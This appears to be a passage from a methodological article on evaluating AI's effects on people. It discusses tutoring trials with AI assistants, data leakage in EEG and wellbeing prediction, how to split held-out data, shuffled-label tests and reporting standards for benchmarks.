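Studies of tutoring have the same problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona school district that offered an AI maths tutor called Goblins to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that the pupils who used it more may have been more motivated to practise maths. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to run a randomised trial.

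### Classrooms in Sierra Leone

Randomised trials of teaching often assign whole classes, because a teacher can't easily give half a class a different lesson. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and classmates, so treating each pupil as an independent observation would be pseudoreplication.

A study at UMass Amherst is the extreme case, with only one section of an economics course in each condition. One section, with 29 students, was encouraged to use AI, and the other, with 28, was barred from it. The researchers found no measurable effect on exam scores. However, any effect of AI cannot be separated from other differences between the two sections, such as the mix of students or the time of day, and having more students in each section would not have fixed this.

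Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the maths classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini assistant that asks questions and rarely gives direct solutions. Teachers were to use it in two of the four maths lessons each week for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs.

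An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran maths tests before and after the trial, and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The tests were separate from the Gemini lessons, and teachers were told not to use Gemini outside those lessons. The scores therefore almost certainly reflect what pupils could do without AI.

Classes with Gemini finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% interval, 0.027 to 0.488, is wide for a trial with so many pupils because the analysis correctly accounted for pupils being grouped in classes. About 30 pupils per class took both tests, 1,423 in all. If, for illustration, results within a class correlated at 0.2, the design effect would be about 6.8 and the effective sample size about 210.

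With only 48 classrooms, chance can leave the groups unequal at the start. The pupils assigned to Gemini began about 0.17 standard deviations behind, and adjusting for this raised the estimated benefit. Without adjustment for earlier scores, the estimated benefit was 0.216 and not statistically significant. Adjusting is standard practice and usually gives a more precise estimate, but a result that depends on it is less certain than it appears from the headline.

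The effect also differed greatly between grades. In grade 8 the benefit was about 0.35 standard deviations, whereas grade 7 classes with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it (−0.078). Only 16 classrooms were in grade 7, so the small loss may be due to chance. Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most.

This trial can say more about the amount of use than the Goblins study, because it compares groups that chance created. About 69% of pupils assigned to Gemini reached the requested 12 hours. If all the benefit went to them, the effect of reaching 12 hours would be roughly:

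0.258 / 0.69 ≈ 0.37

The paper's estimate, from a fuller version of this calculation, is 0.380. The assumption behind it is doubtful, because a pupil who used Gemini for 11 hours presumably learned something too. If so, the true effect of reaching 12 hours is smaller. The 0.258 doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares everyone assigned to Gemini with everyone who wasn't.

Even so, the gain can't be credited to the software alone. Gemini lessons also involved pair work, a class discussion and starter questions that the teacher had to prepare. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but the comparison classes continued with their standard lessons. Google and Fab AI say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. The trial is evidence that teacher-led lessons with Gemini worked better than ordinary lessons in those schools, but it doesn't show what pupils would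 learn using Gemini on their own.

### Instructors at the University of Maryland

A trial at the University of Maryland had the opposite result. The university was planning to offer an AI study assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and the provost asked for a test first. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. They randomized within groups of instructors who taught the same or similar courses. The study covered 2,379 students.

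Within sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

Final grades are a poor way to separate what students can do with AI from what they can do without it. They usually combine exams with coursework, and students in either group could have used ChatGPT or another assistant for work done at home. A lower grade could mean students learned less or handed in fewer assignments.

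The bigger puzzle is that hardly anyone used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, draws attention to the paper's own figure that only about 15% of students with access tried it even once. About 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant affected only the people who used it, their grades would have to fall by an enormous amount to produce the average:

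0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

The corresponding figure for the 0.37 is about 2.5, if use was equally rare in those sections. Neither figure is believable for a tool that many users opened only once. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* page confirms that the findings held even for students who had access to the tool but never used it.

Something other than using the assistant must therefore explain most of the difference. Announcing it might have changed how instructors taught or how students approached the course. Or the 15 instructors who received it may have happened to mark more strictly, or to set fewer online activities, than the 15 who did not. Randomisation makes large differences of this kind unlikely when there are hundreds of instructors, but this trial had only 30, and the comparison between sections of the same course used only some of them. Each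 Maryland instructor had the assistant in all of their sections or in none, whereas many teachers in Sierra Leone taught classes of both kinds, which reduced the influence of any one teacher.

Bartanen considers the findings implausible enough to dismiss. Dismissing the claim that AI tutoring lowers grades is reasonable, particularly since only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. But offering a chatbot could affect a course even if few students open it. A trial could test this by having more instructors each teach one section with the assistant and one without. Both sections would take the same supervised exam, marked by someone who doesn't know which students had access.

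## What the cases share and how to design a benchmark of AI's effects on people

In each of the main cases so far, the test contained something that helped produce the right answer but would be missing or useless in practice. The table lists these cases beside their closest counterparts in studies of AI assistants.

| Case | What training and test shared | Score before repair | Score after repair | Counterpart in measuring AI's effects |
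|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six activities from phone motion | The same people | 98% | 93% | One user's conversations in both training and test data |
| Alzheimer's disease from EEG | The same people, with one diagnosis each | 99.8% | 53.0% | The same, with one label per user, such as "lonely" |
| Forty kinds of object from EEG | The same 25-second blocks | 65.0% | 2.6% | One long session with an assistant, then one without |
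| Pleasantness of music videos from EEG | Segments of the same viewing | Nearly 100% | About 52% | Messages from one conversation that share one rating |
| The same, with whole viewings held out | Test viewings used to choose settings | 84.4% | 62.5% | A judge model tuned on the expert ratings that later validate it |
| Positive or negative film clips from EEG | The same clips | 81.8% | 61.0% | Scenarios that give away the label |
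| Stress from GPS data | Each person's usual state | 70.9% | 0.1 points above the personal baseline | Each user's usual wellbeing |
| Maths practice with GPT Base | The assistant itself | 48% more correct than the comparison group | 17% lower than the comparison group | Users who still have the assistant during the test |

The size of the drop depends mostly on how much of the answer the shared information revealed. It revealed little in the phone study by Saeb and colleagues, but all of it in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, where each person had one diagnosis.

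### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

A model that infers users' state from their conversations, voices or sensor data can recognise individual users, just as an EEG network recognises patients. Using a newer model does not fix this. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* points out that no advance in network design can correct a split that puts the same participants in both the training and test data.

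Holding out users doesn't work for benchmarks that score an assistant's behaviour. ImpactBench has no training set of people, so there is nobody to hold out. It samples behaviours, and its results depend on which ones it includes. GPT-5.6 Terra led GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.2 points on desirable behaviours, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 1.7, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that leaving out either of two source benchmarks reversed the order. GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten on desirable behaviours overall but first on those concerned with supporting creativity. A claim that one assistant is better for people therefore has to hold for behaviours that the benchmark's designers didn't choose, which is a question of sampling and validity.

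Trials don't fit the leakage pattern either, unless they use a predictive model to measure the outcome. Most of the checks below are for predictive models, but stating the claim, fixing the labels and counting people apply to every design.

### Two hundred users and 10,000 conversations

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can infer people's wellbeing from their conversations with an assistant. The developer randomly assigns 50 users to each of four assistants. For ten weeks, each of the 200 users has five conversations a week, or 50 in total. Each conversation starts from one of ten set scenarios, such as a quarrel with a friend, and every user completes all ten every two weeks. Each Sunday, users rate their wellbeing that week from 0 to 100.

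If conversations from the same user correlate at 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.4 = 20.6, and the 10,000 conversations carry about as much information as 485 independent ones.

The first check is to write down what the model is supposed to work on, because "it predicts wellbeing" could mean several things. The second is to hold out whatever that claim treats as new. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) puts this decision before any choice of algorithm or number of folds. A score can be stable over many repetitions without testing the claim, because repeating a record-wise split does not make it a test on new people.

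| The model should work for | Training data | Test data | Test conversations | Equivalent independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 160 users (8,000 conversations) | The other 40 users | 2,000 | 97 |
| Known users in later weeks | All 200 users, weeks 1–8 (8,000) | The same users, weeks 9–10 | 2,000 | 435 |
| New people in new scenarios | 160 users, eight scenarios (6,400) | 40 users, the other two scenarios | 400 | 87 |
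| New people with a new assistant | 150 users of three assistants (7,500) | 50 users of the fourth | 2,500 | 121 |
| New people, new scenarios and later weeks | 160 users, eight scenarios, weeks 1–8 (5,120) | 40 users, two scenarios, weeks 9–10 | 80 | 57 |

The last column assumes that the model's errors also correlate at 0.4 within a user.

Scenarios have to be held out together with people or weeks, so no row holds out scenarios alone. All of a user's conversations in week 3 share one Sunday rating. If eight scenarios were in training and two in the test, the model could identify the user and the week and repeat the rating from training.

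The strictest split leaves 4,800 conversations unused, because adding any of them to either set would make the training and test sets share a user, a scenario or a period. But its 80 test conversations provide more than half as much information as the 2,000 in the first row, since each person contributes two instead of 50. The developer can also repeat the procedure with other groups of users and other pairs of scenarios. Twenty-five rounds would test all 2,000 conversations from the last two weeks. The test period has to stay the same in every round, because otherwise the model would train on conversations that took place after the ones it is tested on.

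The fourth row tests the model on one new assistant at a time. Even after the test is repeated for each of the four assistants, the claim about new assistants rests on only four cases, and adding more users wouldn't fix that weakness.

### Labels and baselines

The third check is that the label comes from outside the system under test. In the example, users should give their ratings on a separate form. If the assistant asks for the rating in the chat, the model can read the answer. If a language model estimates wellbeing from the same conversations, the predictive model only has to learn how that language model makes its estimates.

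The inputs need the same scrutiny. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, widely used in American hospitals, for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics, which typically happens after a doctor has diagnosed sepsis. A chat log could contain a similar clue. If the assistant's safety system detects distress and inserts a helpline number, a model could predict low wellbeing from the number alone, repeating what the safety system had already detected.

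The fourth check is the comparison with a personal baseline, and here the correlation of 0.4 is useful again. If the wellbeing ratings also correlate at 0.4 within a user, differences between users account for 40% of the variance. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100, of which 40 lies between users and 60 within them. Predicting the overall average for everybody gives a typical error of 10. Predicting each user's own average over weeks 1 to 8 gives

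√(60 + 60/8) ≈ 8.2

where the 60/8 is there because eight weeks give only an estimate of someone's usual level. A model with an error of 8.5 beats the overall average comfortably, but for existing users it is worse than a spreadsheet. Its user lift, the measure that DeMasi and colleagues propose, is −0.3 points. For new users, the same 8.5 would be a real achievement.

### Running everything on data with nothing to find

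The fifth check is to rerun the procedure with the labels reassigned at random, so that no real relationship remains. As in the earlier cases, labels that are fixed for each user should be moved between users, and weekly ratings should be moved between weeks of the same user. Weeks with low ratings often come in runs, which shuffling single weeks would break up, so it is safer to shift each user's whole sequence of ratings by a random number of weeks.

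A rerun on shuffled labels has to include every step that uses the labels. Alve (2026) shows why in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, using simulated data from 40 people with no real effect and an analysis that picked the best of eight candidate models. When the shuffled runs used only the winning model, the test wrongly found an effect 24% of the time, although its nominal error rate was 5%. When each shuffled run repeated the search among all eight, the rate was 4%. Trying eight models gives eight chances of a good score by luck, so the comparison is fair only if the shuffled data get the same eight chances. Each rate probably comes from only 25 simulations, with six false alarms in the first case and one in the second, but theory predicts a difference in the same direction.

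Even the division into folds can distort a result. Alve had used the labels to balance the folds, so that each contained a similar share of patients. Keeping those folds while shuffling the labels lowered the average AUC to 0.471, which made the real result look slightly better than it was. Drawing new folds for each shuffle brought the average back to about 0.5.

On real data, the test distinguished between two studies that many readers would have treated alike. Wrist-motion recordings from 55 people, 23 of them with depression, gave an AUC of 0.928, and none of 201 shuffled runs matched it. Phone data from 38 students, seven of them with symptoms of depression, gave an AUC of 0.636. Nine of 57 shuffled runs did at least as well, and the model identified only one of the seven students with symptoms.

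Shuffling labels one record at a time can miss a problem with timing. Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Reproducibility in EEG-Based Machine Learning*, gave random labels to 45 EEG recordings from one person. Accuracy was 0.50 when they labelled each recording separately and 0.88 when neighbouring recordings shared a label. The developer in the wellbeing example can run the same test by randomly labelling whole runs of weeks "low" or "high". If a model still beats chance, it is probably using clues to the date, perhaps users' mentions of holidays or the effects of an update to the assistant.

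A behavioural benchmark can also use a version of this check. Researchers could replace the assistant's replies with bland ones that contain neither the helpful nor the harmful behaviour. The judge model's false-alarm rate is how often it flags either behaviour in those transcripts.

### Choosing a model before opening the test set

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) traces the sixth check to a 2002 demonstration that choosing genes on a full dataset severely biases the measured error, and to a 2006 paper on choosing models. Researchers still fail it. On their 45 recordings, Kinahan and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.46 when they computed the best combinations of electrodes from the training data and 0.94 when they used all the data.

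In the wellbeing example, the developer could fit the candidate models on 128 of the 160 training users, compare them on the other 32, and test the chosen model once on the 40 test users. To support a claim about later weeks, the developer could fit the models on weeks 1 to 6, choose one using weeks 7 and 8, and test it on weeks 9 and 10.

Suppose instead that the developer tries eight models on the 40 test users and reports the best score. With the equivalent of 97 independent conversations, the measured accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction has a standard error of about five percentage points. If all eight models were no better than guessing, which scores 50%, and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 57% on average.

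Nested cross-validation avoids this while using all the data, but it takes more computing. With five outer folds, five inner folds and eight candidates, it requires 5 × (5 × 8 + 1) = 205 training runs, and 99 shuffled repetitions bring the total to 20,500. That is easy for logistic regression but may be impractical for a large network. Baygin and colleagues note that nesting adds little when researchers fix the model in advance and test it once on a large untouched set.

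### Counting people, not conversations

The last check is of the uncertainty around the score. Alve simulated studies of 20, 40 and 80 people with 8 to 30 records each, again with no effect to find and with whole people held out for testing. Treating every record as independent produced a "significant" result in 70% to 80% of the studies. Adding people didn't help, because the analysis still treated each person's records as independent. Resampling people instead of records cut the rate to between 10% and 17%, and the full shuffling test cut it to between 2.5% and 10%.

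Baygin and colleagues use a simpler rule. When the claim is about new people, they count 600 EEG segments from 30 people as 30 observations. This is the design-effect formula with a correlation of 1, and it is right when each person has a single label. By that rule, the wellbeing study has 200 observations, and its test on new people has 40. The figure of 485 applies only if wellbeing really varies from week to week, and even then it is slightly too high because the five conversations in a week share a rating. Counting ratings instead of conversations gives 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 435.

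A report on the first split in the table should therefore state that the test set has 40 users as well as 2,000 conversations, and calculate its confidence interval by resampling users. For a yes-or-no prediction with accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Treating the conversations as independent would understate it as about 2 points.

### What strict tests cost

A strict test leaves less data for training than the finished product will have. The strictest split above trains the model on about half the conversations and four-fifths of the users, so its score is probably somewhat lower than a model trained on all the data would get.

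Strict estimates are also noisier. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) compared the two kinds of split on Parkinson's voice recordings. With nothing else changed, the AUC was 0.892 when the data were split by record and 0.693 when they were split by person. But the 95% interval for that difference ran from 0.087 to 0.330, and the study's main subject-wise analysis gave an AUC of 0.780. Some of its test groups contained only one or two healthy people. For Alve's 38 students, the AUC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82 across six ways of dividing them up, so the choice of division could have changed the published conclusion.

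A strict test usually misses a weak effect in a small group. In Alve's simulations with 80 people, the shuffling test detected a strong effect 92.5% of the time but an effect half as large only 17.5% of the time. A null result from such a study is therefore only weak evidence that chat logs contain no traces of wellbeing.

Removing confounds also leaves less data. In his part of the exchange by Little and colleagues, Gaël Varoquaux describes a study that estimated people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, so the researchers also tested the model on a subset in which age and movement were unrelated. In the wellbeing study, unhappy users might write more at night, so the developer could test on a subset in which the hour and the ratings are unrelated. Varoquaux warns against building the training data this way, because it discards data and produces a model that works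 only when the confound stays fixed.

The most serious objection to testing on new people is that it is too pessimistic if the product will have data on its users. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), which concerns cuffless blood-pressure monitoring, argues that whether a split counts as leakage depends on the claim. By that argument, sharing people between training and test can be appropriate for comparing methods within a defined group. Leakage does depend on the claim, which is why the table above includes a row for known users. But comparing methods this way needs care, because a record-wise split can distort comparisons as well as single scores, as it did in the study of knee surgery patients. In the wellbeing example, testing on later weeks suits a product that has data on its users and is also the most precise option.

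Stricter evaluation doesn't always eliminate a result. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, which used recordings from 121 children, methods based on hand-designed features lost more than 24 points under a subject-wise split, but a small neural network still reached 72.7%.

### Reporting standards

Readers can't see most of these checks unless researchers report them. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on REFORMS, a 32-item reporting checklist. Authors who follow it name the population their claim is about, give the number of individuals as well as rows, and explain how they selected the final model and why their baselines are appropriate. Three items cover leakage: whether every processing step used only training data, how the authors handled related or duplicate records, and whether each input is legitimate. Another item covers how they calculated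 the uncertainty.

The evidence that checklists help is encouraging but indirect. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with code and data in 2018, and over 75% did after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. More sharing makes errors easier to find, but these figures don't show that papers had fewer errors. A promise to share data is less useful than sharing it with the paper. Of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors offered to share data on request, 93% had authors who didn't provide it when asked.

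Kinahan and colleagues propose a shorter document for EEG models, with sections on how researchers recorded the data, processed it and tuned the model. They use "subject-wise" for dividing one person's data into training and test sets, which is close to the opposite of what Saeb and colleagues mean by it. Because the same name can describe different splits, authors should also state which people, weeks and scenarios were in each set.

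REFORMS covers research in which a model's performance is the evidence, so it fits the wellbeing example well and a benchmark like ImpactBench only partly. A benchmark of assistants' behaviour should also state which models wrote the scenarios, played the users and judged the results, how much the scores change when those steps are rerun, and which scenarios developers could have seen. Current practice falls far short of this. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, of which only 16% used any statistical testing and more than a fifth did not define what they were measuring.

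### Measuring outcomes after the conversation ends

Even a perfect score on the wellbeing example would not show how an assistant affects people. Showing that requires comparing groups, using measurements made later.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for optional follow-ups with users days or weeks after a conversation. They suggest combining established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures several aspects of flourishing, with questions about the decision or habit the user wanted help with. They also want developers to repeat the same evaluations after every major update. This matters for any long study because if the assistant changes in week 5, participants are in effect receiving a different treatment from then on.

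They discuss the objection that such measures are noisy and patchy and invite surveillance. They reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which may affect people's lives without anyone checking, and that follow-ups can be voluntary and collect very little. This reply addresses privacy better than noise. People who answer a questionnaire a month later may differ from those who don't, and if one assistant drives its unhappiest users away, its remaining users will look content. Researchers should therefore follow up everyone they assigned to each assistant, including those who stopped using it, and report how many replied.

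The noise also sets a minimum number of users for a trial. With 100 users per assistant and one follow-up rating each, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The gain from the Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone was smaller, at 0.26. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take roughly 390 users per assistant, though adjusting for each user's ratings before the trial would reduce that number.

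Follow-ups could also show whether behavioural scores predict how users fare. Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring single replies for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting users to consider another person's perspective, but say that researchers must first validate these markers against real outcomes. Randomly assigning users to two versions of the same assistant, only one of which shows the behaviour, would be a far stronger test than checking whether assistants with better scores have users who fare better. That comparison has only one data point per assistant, so with ten assistants a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.
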